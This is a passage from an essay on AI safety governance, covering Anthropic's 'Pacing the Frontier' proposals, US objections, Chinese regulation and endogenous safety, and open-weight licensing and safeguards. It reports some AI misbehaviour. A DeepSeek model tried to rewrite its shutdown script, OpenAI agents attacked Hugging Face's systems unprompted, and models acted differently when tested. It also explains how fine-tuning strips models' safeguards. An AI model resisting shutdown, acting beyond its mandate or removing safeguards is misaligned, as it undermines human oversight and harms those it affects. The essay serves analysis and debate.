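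A more basic objection is that a promise to stop matters only when stopping would hurt the company, and Anthropic withdrew its promise before the cases where stopping would have hurt most. Its competitors can use the collective-action argument too, and if all of them do, nobody stops. The argument may still be correct, because the public may be no safer if one careful company drops out and the others continue at the same speed. In that case, though, it is an argument for a law, since only a rule that binds all the companies would solve the problem. Anthropic drew that conclusion itself after more than two years of trying to make engineering rules work voluntarily. It called effective government engagement "both necessary and achievable", which implies that voluntary engineering rules are not enough.

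Anthropic expected to keep revising the policy, which still contains thresholds. In November 2026 the company said it had met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*).

### Requests for rules

In his June essay, Amodei explained why he had waited until 2026 to ask for binding rules. In 2023 and 2024, he wrote, nobody knew exactly what form the dangers would take or how to test for them, so Anthropic supported laws that made companies disclose what they were doing. He thought the risks had since become clear, above all because Anthropic's Mythos Preview model had shown what AI could do in cyberattacks. He proposed mandatory tests, based on the Federal Aviation Administration's certification of aircraft, for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated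 AI research that could bring about the other three sooner.

Amodei had therefore held a temporary version of the priority claim, in which engineers first learn what the dangers are and legislators then act. But Anthropic had admitted only four months earlier that its tests couldn't settle whether a model was dangerous in biology, and a government agency would have the same trouble. Still, an agency can be cautious more easily than a single company can. If Anthropic holds back a safe model, a competitor gains, whereas an agency can hold every company to the same standard.

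On 28 July, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. It had 1,134 signatures at launch (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). A later copy (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026) lists 1,386, including Amodei, Kaplan and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The signatories warned that AI might soon automate AI research, so that capabilities could grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them. They argued that no company or country wants to slow down alone, and that no one yet has the means to slow everyone down together. They asked the US government to support international work on the "technical and governance tools" needed for a deliberate slowdown.

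They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, and they did not propose a licence, a limit on capabilities or a test for when to use the tools. ABC7's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) made the request sound stronger than it was. The modest wording probably helped attract signatures, since people could sign while disagreeing completely about when to slow down.

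Still, the signatories asked for governance tools as well as technical ones, so they rejected the view that technical work is enough. Sutskever signed even though his company, Safe Superintelligence, had come closer than any other to presenting safety as a purely technical matter. In a comment beside the letter, he wrote that the plan "works only if it is done internationally", and that a bad implementation could make things worse.

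By September, Amodei (2026) wanted a slowdown, and he gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. AI had begun to speed up the building of better AI, and agents that OpenAI was testing had attacked the systems of another company, Hugging Face, without anyone asking them to. He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about the alignment problems of stronger ones. Current models do show those problems, so he believed researchers could use an extra year or two to reduce the risk greatly.

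He proposed three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators roughly the access its employees have, as some banks do with government supervisors. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, their governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian governments. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. The second could break antitrust law, which forbids companies to collude at their customers' expense, because competitors would be agreeing to improve their products more slowly.

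### The case against new rules

Within days of the essay, some customers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, accusing them of illegally coordinating a slowdown that could harm paying subscribers, according to AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). OpenAI had just disclosed that it had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. Yildirim (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount*, describes widespread suspicion about their motives. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the industry's request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". They object to removing a rule that already binds the companies, which is quite different from the usual complaint that rules slow companies down.

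David Sacks, who chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down if they wanted to and stop asking for anything in return. Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that he said the two companies could simply "agree not to build it" if they didn't want superintelligence. He said they wanted antitrust law suspended so they could form a cartel. He also accused them of wanting an approval process to replace product liability, the law that makes companies pay for harm from defective products.

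Sacks rejects approval in advance but accepts liability, which is also a policy. Liability avoids one of the engineers' main objections, since no official has to know beforehand which technique will work. But it only weakly deters the worst disasters, because a company can't pay more than it owns. From 9 December 2026, European Union law will go further than Amodei does by treating software as a product under strict liability, so an injured person won't have to prove carelessness.

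Amodei's later proposals don't fit the accusation about replacing liability. In the November sequel, he wrote that obeying an AI law should not protect a company from being sued (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). He wanted companies to pay when they failed to take reasonable care, and he wanted regulation as well.

Sacks also thinks the fears are exaggerated. White, in *AI safeguards debate marches on for US policymakers, AI developers*, reports that Sacks called the idea of humanity's coming extinction a "hoax" that people were pumping through the media. Hallas (2026), in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*, reports that he also suggested someone had "orchestrated" a researcher's resignation from Anthropic, which had set off much of the September debate. The case for testing models doesn't depend on predictions of extinction,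 some of which may be overconfident, as Sacks believes. Amodei's nearest-term worry was that a swarm of agents could take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, which would be reason enough to test for that ability.

Sacks's argument about China is harder to answer. Moriarty (2026), in *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*, reports that in June Sacks put the American lead at only six to nine months and warned that overregulation could lose it. Brett Guthrie, the Republican who chairs the House committee that would handle an AI bill, told the conference White covered that it would be "extremely naive" to expect China to copy American restraint, though he accepted that there should be guardrails of some kind. A short lead limits how long the United States could slow down alone, but it doesn't show that rules in general are harmful.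 A requirement to protect model weights from theft, for example, would help preserve the lead.

Investors have made a broader case. Marc Andreessen, co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, argued in a June 2023 essay that AI could greatly improve medicine, education and productivity, so slowing it down would itself do harm. He also suspected large companies of seeking regulatory capture. He wrote that using AI to commit crimes is already illegal, so the police should enforce existing laws. He dismissed the idea of AI turning on people, arguing that software is not alive and has no goals.

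Andreessen's firm invests in start-ups that new rules might burden, which is a reason to check his argument but doesn't refute it. He is right that delay does harm, particularly to people with diseases that AI might help to cure. Amodei says the same, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. The claim that software has no goals looks weaker now that OpenAI's agents have attacked systems that nobody told them to attack. Whether the agents had goals in some deeper sense makes no practical difference to the victim. Existing criminal law doesn't deal well with that case, because no person intended the crime. Andreessen came closest of anyone in this debate to rejecting policy on AI safety altogether, though even he relied on ordinary law to deal with misuse.

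The political scientist Dave Karpf starts from nearly the opposite assumption, that technology develops where the money is unless regulation changes the incentives. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning that competition and preparing to sell shares to the public. He wanted someone outside the industry to set the pace.

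### The delay of November 2026

On 30 November, Anthropic did some of what Sacks had told it to do. It postponed pretraining its next generation of models by at least six weeks, until January. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of data. Anthropic planned to use the time to improve the security of the weights and the model's alignment. Constantin reports that no incident had caused the delay, that more than 100 technical staff were moving to safety and security work, and that Anthropic had also paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved. The company would also wait 14 days after training a model more capable than its predecessors before using it for research on building better models.

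Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the postponement would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The postponement stops one training run, but staff can keep researching better methods with the models they already have.

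Both assessments can be right, because Amodei was considering how much the delay might hurt Anthropic and Lifland was estimating how much time everyone else would gain. Lifland's estimate is only as reliable as the model behind it, which describes how AI speeds up AI research, and it doesn't count any benefit from six weeks of better security and alignment work. But it weakens Sacks's suggestion that companies can simply slow down by themselves. They can, but one company's six-week delay may give the public very little extra time.

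The waiting periods would do more. Amodei proposed that the law require 60 to 90 days at first. Lifland estimated how much such waits would delay two milestones if companies kept to them throughout the period of rapid progress. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate the delay to superintelligence.

| Waiting period | Full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
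|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |

Both sets of estimates rest on the same group's modelling, so neither independently confirms the other. On these figures, the proposed waits would fall well short of the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for in September. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, criticised the 14 days more harshly. His *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) compares Anthropic to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 kilometres an hour to 85.

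Alongside the delay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out five principles for a federal law: the waiting period, risk assessments, mandatory outside testing, evaluators inside the companies, and a rule for pacing the frontier. Amodei said the pacing rule would block models that reach certain capability thresholds "without corresponding improvements in safety and security" (quoted in Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). This is very close to the promise Anthropic dropped in February, but it would bind every leading company and the government would enforce it. OpenAI's leaders proposed their own limits on the same day.

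Making the rule law would solve the collective-action problem, but it wouldn't make the thresholds easier to measure. Lifland supports giving the government power to block models, but he expects disputes over judgment calls because the science of risk assessment is so immature. He would rather limit how much computing power companies can use for AI research.

Lifland's larger disagreement with Amodei is about whether to pause. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He believes that careful companies under sensible laws can make the risks very small. Lifland thinks that aligning superintelligence with high confidence will take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. He therefore wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and try very hard to negotiate a slowdown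 with China. If China was determined to race anyway, he would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing.

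## Chinese laboratories and institutes: technical safety under state rules

A company needs government approval before it can offer an AI service to the Chinese public. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates the internet, keeps a registry of approved services, and a provincial review comes before the national one. For about six months in 2023, Chinese companies with models comparable to ChatGPT could not launch them because officials were still writing the standards. Nathan Labenz, who hosts the podcast Cognitive Revolution and spent two weeks in China in July 2026, reports in its *Nathan Goes to China* that companies now deal with the CAC every week and sometimes every day. Other rules cover recommendation algorithms, labels on AI-generated content and AI companions.

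China already has AI laws, and criticising the state openly is risky, so it makes little sense to argue there, as some Americans do, that a country should try engineering before law. Chinese engineers who see safety as a technical matter instead argue about what kind of engineering the rules should lead to, and about dangers that remain after a company has satisfied the regulator.

### Anquan and public statements

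The Chinese word anquan (安全) means both safety and security, so an official who promises AI anquan may be thinking of faulty models, stolen data or public order. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), Paul Triolo writes that in China the word has more often referred to public safety and social stability than to AI systems escaping human control. He thought this was beginning to change at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC) in Shanghai in July 2026.

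President Xi Jinping told the conference that safeguards against loss of control must improve. He also asked for monitoring and emergency systems to keep AI under human control, so Labenz thinks the cynical reading, that Xi meant control of society, is incomplete.

The tests officials ask companies to run are better evidence of their priorities than the wording of their speeches. Chen (2026), in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*, reports that a state-led benchmark begun that summer addresses concerns such as data leaks and hallucinations (false claims a model presents as fact). A state-affiliated think tank had earlier acknowledged the danger of losing control of AI but ranked it a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term, according to *AI Safety in China #24* by Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that studies AI safety.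 By September the regulator itself was warning about loss of control and the use of AI in biology (Concordia AI, *AI Safety in China*, 2026), so official attention seems to be widening.

Scientists' speeches need careful reading too. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, an essay based mostly on Chinese-language sources, explains that people who know the system avoid contradicting the Communist Party's guidelines, and that prominent people sometimes repeat a message because they were told to. But experts have considerable freedom to comment on their own field where the leadership has not settled on a view. Scientists made many of these statements to Chinese audiences and nobody promoted them abroad, so they are unlikely to be aimed at foreigners. Some may be meant to impress colleagues, since talking about distant dangers makes a person look farsighted.

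The speeches are therefore fairly good evidence of which dangers a scientist takes seriously, but poor evidence of his opinion of the government. A scientist who never complains about the CAC may approve of it, not care, or be cautious. Technical criticism seems safer. For example, Concordia AI runs a public website, in Chinese and English, on which Chinese models mostly do worse on safety than the leading American ones.

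### Safety as compliance

Alvin Wang Graylin, another observer at WAIC, reported that China's leading laboratories generally treat safety as a compliance obligation and that developers already find the rules burdensome. The developers said this in private, which may be why it rarely appears in speeches. Graylin found that regulators look mainly at information security and at whether AI-generated content avoids politically sensitive subjects. A laboratory can therefore work hard on anquan and still do very little about biological weapons or models that resist control.

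Labenz saw the results of this work when he asked Chinese chatbots sensitive questions. Sometimes an answer began to appear, then vanished, and a refusal replaced it. The model had started to answer, but a second program was checking its output and cut it off. This design suits Chinese rules, which apply to the service a company offers and not to the underlying model. People he met defended regulating the service because the newest models are far too large to run on a laptop, so what matters is the business that makes one available. That argument works well for a disturbed person at home, but it is weaker for a criminal group that can rent servers, especially outside China, where the CAC can't shut a service down.

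The public record fits Graylin's description. SemiAnalysis, a California research firm, reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and September 2026. It found published safety test results for 31 of them, and only nine models had results available by launch, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). Companies may have run tests that they kept private, and the count includes models released before ChatGPT.

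Concordia AI's 2026 report on the state of AI safety in China counted companies instead of releases, which gave a more favorable figure. Five of ten major companies had recently published a safety evaluation with a model, though not with every model. Labenz, who cites the report, had the impression that established companies such as Alibaba and Tencent did this more than start-ups, perhaps because they have more to lose.

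Several Chinese companies had also joined the Seoul commitments of 2024, in which AI developers promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reports that none of the Chinese signatories had done so a year later, and that compliance was patchy elsewhere too. Labenz guesses that Chinese companies see setting standards as the government's job and would feel they were overstepping if they published their own. If he is right, a missing company policy suggests deference to the government more than indifference to safety, though that doesn't make the company's models any safer.

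DeepSeek, one of China's best-known developers, published its own policy on 3 December 2026, covering cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, reports that the company assigns each new model to one of three tiers in each area by comparing it with the best models available. An ethics committee of at least seven people must approve releasing the weights of any model in the upper two tiers. Its members come from DeepSeek's management, safety, legal and product teams, among others, and the company invites outside experts when it sees a need. Liu doubts whether companies will keep such voluntary promises when safety conflicts with commercial interests, and Anthropic's experience with its own policy suggests the doubt is reasonable.

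Several people told Graylin that American limits on chip exports make Chinese AI less safe, because a laboratory short of computing power is more likely to cut corners. That is plausible, but anyone who wanted more chips would have a reason to say it. More chips would also not guarantee more testing, since OpenAI had far more computing power than its Chinese competitors and still didn't give its Superalignment team the amount it had promised.

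### Endogenous safety

Zhou Bowen directs Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute that trains its own large models, and earlier spent more than a decade at IBM in the United States. Trivium China's *Policy advisor criticizes AI safety practices* (2026) reports his complaint that companies build models first and add safety guardrails later. The alternative is endogenous safety, the Chinese term for safety that comes from a model's design and training. Zhou describes it as a shift from "make AI safe" to "make safe AI".

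In the United States, people often argue that regulators can't supply safety because it must be built in. Zhou published his version of this argument in *China Cyberspace*, the CAC's official magazine, as advice about what China should do.

A recent test supports his complaint. In November 2026 Concordia AI gave a DeepSeek model a chance to rewrite the script that would shut it down. The model tried to do so 40% of the time without the company's guardrails and 12% of the time with them, according to *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). The guardrails helped, but they work from outside the model, so anyone who downloads the weights gets the model without them.

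#### The AI-45° Law

Zhou set out his main principle, the AI-45° Law, in a speech at WAIC in 2024. Despite its name, the law is a recommendation that safety should improve as fast as capability. On a graph of safety against capability, a laboratory that followed it would move along the line y = x, which rises at 45 degrees. A model below the line is more capable than it is safe. METR had published a similar graph shortly before the speech, and *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* suggests that this graph may have influenced him.

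Drawing the idea as a line makes it look more exact than it is, because capability and safety have no common unit. Suppose a model scores 60 on a capability test and 40 on a safety test, which puts it below the line. If the testers switch to an easier safety test and it scores 70, the same model is now above the line. Concordia AI plots scores of this general kind for 47 models and finds that closed models, mostly American, are at or slightly above the line, while open-weight models, mostly Chinese, tend to fall below it. The plot is useful for comparing the models with one another, but whether a given model is above or below the line means much less.

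The principle also affects when to do safety research. Labenz takes it to imply that there is little point in building strong protections against capabilities that don't exist yet. OpenAI's Superalignment team assumed the opposite. Amodei thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have taught researchers little, which is closer to Zhou's view.

The paper that proposed the law also arranges safety techniques in three layers. In the lowest, developers train a model to behave approximately as they want. In the middle, they can intervene in the system for finer and more reliable control. In the top, the model reflects on its own actions and the values it is supposed to have. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* objects that some items in the scheme, such as working out the mechanisms inside a large model, are research goals and not yet reliable techniques. It is also unclear how well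 the techniques would work on a system as capable as a person.

#### SafeWork-R1

Zhou's main attempt to put "make safe AI" into practice is a line of research called SafeWork. Its key product is a model called SafeWork-R1, and the training has two main stages:

1. Supervised fine-tuning on chains of thought. Developers show the model problems together with written-out reasoning that leads to an answer, and adjust its parameters until it tends to reason in a similar way.
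2. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model attempts problems, a checking procedure scores each attempt, and training makes the kinds of reasoning that scored well more likely.

The second stage works best when a checker can verify an answer, as it can with a sum or a program that has to pass a test. It is harder to verify that a reply is safe. A model trained this way learns to be safe by the checker's standard, so it will probably miss dangers that the checker misses.

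The main criticism of SafeWork-R1 is that developers of the most capable language models already use both stages. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* finds no obvious fundamental difference between SafeWork-R1 and the standard procedure. Researchers who promise safety by design usually look for a different kind of system, one that people can understand more easily or whose behaviour they can guarantee mathematically. Other SafeWork projects aim to check AI-written code, prevent hallucinations and save computing power, which is useful but less relevant to the worst dangers.

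Zhou could reply that even ordinary training changes the model itself, so its effects are copied with the weights, unlike those of a filter. This is true, but if endogenous safety means only safety training, the first person who tries to remove it from an open-weight model may succeed.

Triolo has a higher opinion of the Shanghai laboratory. He was impressed by OpenCompass, its platform for running hundreds of tests on open and closed models, and he argues that training large models gives its staff knowledge that outside testers lack. He praises how the laboratory tests models, and the criticism concerns how it trains them, so both may be right.

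However, testing is effective only if someone has to act on the results. China has no single official tester of AI models. The China AI Safety and Development Association, which the Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes as the country's self-declared counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes, is a network of organisations. Triolo found little public evidence that the Shanghai laboratory has legal authority to examine other companies' models before release, or that its findings automatically affect the regulator's decisions. The laboratory also develops models that compete with those it might judge. The government, not engineers, would have to solve both problems by deciding who may test what, and what happens to a model that fails.

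### Verification in place of trust

In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong Ting (2026), an associate professor at Tsinghua University, asks how countries that distrust each other could believe each other's claims about safety. She starts from her own distrust of American practice. When Anthropic first gave its Mythos model only to selected institutions, she argues, mostly American standards determined how dangerous it was considered, and access depended more on geopolitical camp than on safety record. She thinks that terms such as "responsible scaling" and "frontier threshold" now also serve as tools of industrial policy, protecting certain firms and making export controls seem legitimate. In the United States, David Sacks makes a similar accusation against Anthropic, though he worries about a cartel rather than about foreigners being shut out.

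Dong argues that the two countries should start cooperating before they rebuild trust, the reverse of what advocates of cooperation often advise. Cold War rivals agreed to arms control without trusting each other because each side could check on the other through seismic monitoring, satellite images and on-site inspections. For AI, she proposes that third parties run repeatable tests before a model's release for abilities such as writing attack code, spreading dangerous knowledge and deceiving people. After release, the system would keep tamper-evident records of which model ran, what tools it used and what it did. With modern cryptography, a developer could prove such facts to an outsider without revealing the model's weights or data.

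Dong concedes that it would be "naive" to expect verification to take politics completely out of technology. Governments would still argue about where to draw the red lines and where the test data came from. Arms control offers only limited guidance, since AI models are opaque, change quickly and may behave differently when they recognise a test. She therefore wants checks to be continuous, independent and jointly designed, on the assumption that states will try to evade them.

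The concession covers a great deal, because although a record can prove that a particular model passed a particular test, people still have to choose the test, decide what counts as passing and act when a developer fails. Dong's machinery would make an agreement easier to check but can't replace it. It could still be valuable, because distrust is a major obstacle to an agreement. Several people at WAIC told Graylin, without prompting, that they supported an international standard for safety evaluation modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. The people he met were willing to cooperate but doubted that the United States would keep its word.

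All of Dong's examples of self-interested standards are American. She does not discuss how an outsider would check the CAC's approvals, though her principle applies equally to them.

### Shields, law and supervision

Chinese scientists disagree about whether to slow AI down. Huang Tiejun chairs the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a state-backed institute that was among the first in China to develop large language models. He signed the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause on models larger than GPT-4, and in mid-2025 he still credited the letter for the fact that GPT-5 had not appeared. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* points out that this is implausible, since OpenAI had released several other important models in the meantime.

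In the same interview, though, Huang said the right response to danger was to strengthen defences rather than slow the technology. He argued that nobody should blunt a spear because it might be too sharp when they could build stronger shields. The two views are compatible if a pause gives defenders time to catch up, but he didn't say so.

Shields make most sense against outside dangers, such as a cyberattack that defenders can prepare for by repairing their software. It is less clear what would count as a shield against a model that deceives the people training it. Huang also wants society to invest as much in dealing with risks as in development, but doubts it will. His institute has produced relatively little safety research.

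Zhang Bo, who helped establish AI research at Tsinghua in 1978, thinks the remedy depends on whether anyone meant harm. He wants mandatory rules against deliberate misuse, enforced through law and public opinion. For accidents, he recommends rigorous evaluation, supervision from research through use, and preparations for putting things right afterwards. This division has merit. Training may teach a model to refuse fraudsters, but only the law can punish them, and the threat of punishment can't prevent a fault that nobody knows about.

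Under Zhang's scheme, the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face was an accident, because nobody had asked for it. A company that knowingly releases a faulty model, but intends no harm, is harder to classify. Another evaluation would add little, since the company already knows about the fault, and supervision would help only if the supervisor could stop the release.

Zhang is also less hopeful than Zhou that safety can keep up with capability. He argues that an intelligent machine needs some freedom and initiative, so people can't expect it to obey them completely. In 2022 he said that people had already lost control of machines whose intelligence was still rudimentary. As chief scientist of RealAI, which sells AI security products, he has a financial interest in such warnings, though he was giving them before ChatGPT made the subject fashionable.

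### Comparison with the United States

Chinese and American researchers work on many of the same problems. Concordia AI counted 57 Chinese papers on frontier AI safety in April 2026, up from about 36 in June 2025, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). In 2023 there were only a couple a month. Labenz estimates that the United States and other English-speaking countries produce between 50 and a few hundred papers a month. He found close Western counterparts for many of the Chinese papers, including work on models that copy themselves and models that behave differently when they notice a test. These figures measure how much researchers publish, and companies may use little of it.

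Chinese and American safety researchers differ more in where they work than in what they study. Of the 28 key groups in Concordia AI's report, 20 are at universities, and researchers at Shanghai AI Laboratory helped write about one paper in ten. China has nothing like the American network of nonprofits in which much of the field began. EconoTimes quotes Nick Corvino, who wrote about the problem for the newsletter ChinaTalk, as saying that independent safety researchers have "basically no money". Foreign nonprofits can't easily make up the difference, because they have to register an office or work through a Chinese partner. A Chinese researcher who thinks her employer is careless therefore has fewer places to go than an American, who can move to a nonprofit, or resign and say why, as Jan Leike did.

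Chinese safety researchers may also talk less about politics. Labenz asked a professor who had published extensively on AI safety whether colleagues had read *AI 2027*, a well-known American scenario of rapid AI progress, and the professor said no, because it was "too political". When Labenz asked whether anyone was trying to base a model's values on Confucian thought, another professor replied that his generation were all engineers and had not studied philosophy. Their attitude may be similar to that of Erin Cech's American students, who came to see policy as less important to their training. Two conversations prove little, but they suggest that engineers can regard policy as somebody else's job even under strong rules.

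Binding rules have not given China safer models overall. Labenz thinks the strongest American safeguards are better than the Chinese ones, although American companies have faced fewer rules. He thinks the gap would be slim without OpenAI and Anthropic. Those two companies' decisions may therefore explain more of it than national law does. Chinese rules did change behaviour where the government cared most, since companies delayed launches and built filters for political content. Companies did much less about dangers the regulator rarely asked about.

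Zhou comes close to saying that technical work should have priority, but he also advises the regulator. Zhang wants mandatory law for misuse, and Dong wants technical checks that countries design together. None of them argues that policy does more harm than good, perhaps because they don't believe it or because they think it unwise to say so in public.

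## Open-source developers: openness in place of rules

Code published on condition that nobody uses it to build weapons is not open-source software, even if everyone else may copy it freely. The movement's definition, which dates from the late 1990s, rules out such conditions. The Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source Definition (Annotated)* (2006) explains each clause. Clause 5 forbids licences to discriminate against any person or group, and clause 6 forbids them to restrict a program's use in any field, such as business or genetic research.

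The drafters' reasons were practical. They wanted as many contributors as possible, and they wanted commercial users to feel welcome. They didn't mention safety or any distrust of governments. But they kept policy out of licences even where a law already existed. The United States restricts exports of some software, and an open-source licence can remind people of that law but cannot include the restriction in its own terms.

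This only stops developers from adding rules of their own. Everyone must still obey the law, but any ban on harmful uses has to come from a government. That is awkward for developers who also distrust governments, and it helps explain why they rely so heavily on strangers to inspect and repair the product.

### Licences against harmful uses

Some AI developers tried to put safety rules into licences anyway. The RAIL Initiative promotes Responsible AI Licenses, which let people use a model but forbid certain uses, such as breaking the law or predicting whether someone will commit a crime. By January 2024, more than 41,000 repositories on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models, used one of these licences.

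The Free Software Foundation, which campaigned for the freedom to share and change software before the term "open source" existed, condemned "Responsible AI" licences as "nonfree and unethical" in a letter that wxie (2026) summarises in *RAIL*. Slashdot's *Free Software Foundation Says 'Responsible AI' Licenses Which Restrict Harmful Uses* reproduces an extract in which the foundation argues that denying people a program also prevents them from using it for the common good. One Slashdot commenter added that "harmful" is subjective. Both objections are strong against a vague clause but less convincing against a ban on making images of child abuse, because hardly anyone would dispute that this is harmful.

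Enforcement is the bigger problem. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, point out that people allegedly used Meta's models for Chinese military purposes although the licence explicitly prohibited it. To enforce a licence, the developer of a published model has to discover the misuse, identify who is responsible and find a court with jurisdiction over them. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (2025) argues that developers don't yet have the tools for even the first step. Restrictions also get lost when someone modifies a model and uploads the new version.

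Stable Diffusion, an early open-weight image generator, came with a licence meant to prevent misuse. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that modified open-weight image generators have since become the most common tools for making synthetic child abuse material. People who make such images already risk prison in many countries, so a licence is unlikely to deter them. It may still influence a hospital or a bank, whose lawyers read the terms. The licences therefore bind mainly people who were going to behave well anyway, a fault engineers often find in laws.

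### Inspection and the XZ Utils backdoor

The movement relies on a procedure instead of rules. Somebody notices a fault in the code and reports it publicly, somebody writes a fix, and the maintainer (the person who decides what goes into the official version) accepts it and releases an update. Eric Raymond, a programmer and early advocate of open source, summed up the hope as "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". The Open Source Initiative adds in its notes that people need to be able to experiment with changes and pass them on, not just read the code.

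In March 2024 this procedure narrowly prevented a disaster. An overworked volunteer had for years maintained XZ Utils, a set of data-compression tools that most Linux systems include. In 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan began sending him useful improvements. Other accounts, probably fake, complained about slow progress and pressed him to accept more help. He eventually gave Jia Tan authority to publish releases, and in early 2024 Jia Tan published one with a hidden backdoor that could have let an attacker take over computers that accept remote logins.

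Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found the backdoor in XZ Utils because logins on a test machine were taking about half a second longer than they should. He wasn't checking the software for security. By then the bad release had reached mainly test versions of Linux, and distributors withdrew it within days.

Openness deserves credit for the backdoor's discovery, because Freund could trace the delay into somebody else's code and show everyone what he had found. A customer who noticed the same delay in a closed product might have got no further than a support desk. But the backdoor had been public for about a month, and nobody found it by reading the code. The attacker had hidden most of it in test files that are unintelligible to a human reader, and had put a piece needed to activate it only in the packaged releases, not in the public repository where reviewers normally look.

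The attack also depended on a tired maintainer who needed help. Some of the richest companies used his work, but the licence did not require them to pay him or review his releases. More people reading the code would not have solved that problem. Paid maintainers, or a rule that two people must approve each release, might have made the infiltration much harder, and both are changes to how people work. One detected attack doesn't show how many others succeeded. It also doesn't show that closed software is safer, since spies can get jobs at companies too.

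### Why the procedure only partly works for models

A model's weights are billions of numbers. They are more like the attacker's unreadable test files than source code, so nobody can find a backdoor or a bad motive by reading them.

Anyone with the weights can still attack the model as a criminal would, study its internal workings and check whether the developer's claims are true. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint work of Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) note that some alignment research is impossible without this access. But most developers who call their models open source withhold the training data, so an outsider who finds a fault often can't trace it to its cause.

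Models differ most from ordinary software in how they can be repaired. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outsiders found that the new version flattered users and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the old version. Casper and colleagues point out that it couldn't have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people download more than 3 million times a month, because existing copies would have kept working.

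Old copies of faulty software survive too, but their owners usually want the repair because the fault endangers them. Someone who wants a model without safeguards has no reason to install better ones, and is free to modify the model to remove those it has. According to Tse and colleagues, a small number of harmful examples can undo a model's safety training, and an attacker can get the model to write them. Once one person has done this and uploaded the result, people with no technical skill can download it. Casper and colleagues count thousands of text models that people have altered specifically to disable safeguards. Fine-tuning (further training) on harmless material can also weaken safety training by accident.

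### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the weights

If users can remove a model's refusals, developers could try to limit the dangerous knowledge it contains. This is close to the endogenous safety that Zhou Bowen recommends in China, because anyone who downloads the weights also gets the protection.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) tested the idea by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. Their stricter filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a list of suspicious biological words, about 8% of the pretraining documents. The filtered models did much worse than unfiltered ones on questions about weapons-related biology and about as well on everything else. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on the missing material, as an attacker might. Earlier safeguards had failed within a few hundred steps of such training,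 but the filtered models still resisted after 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words).

An attacker can still get around the filter. When the researchers supplied the missing information in the prompt, as a search tool might, the filtered models could use it. None of the defences they tried stopped an attack that combined fine-tuning with looking up the missing information.

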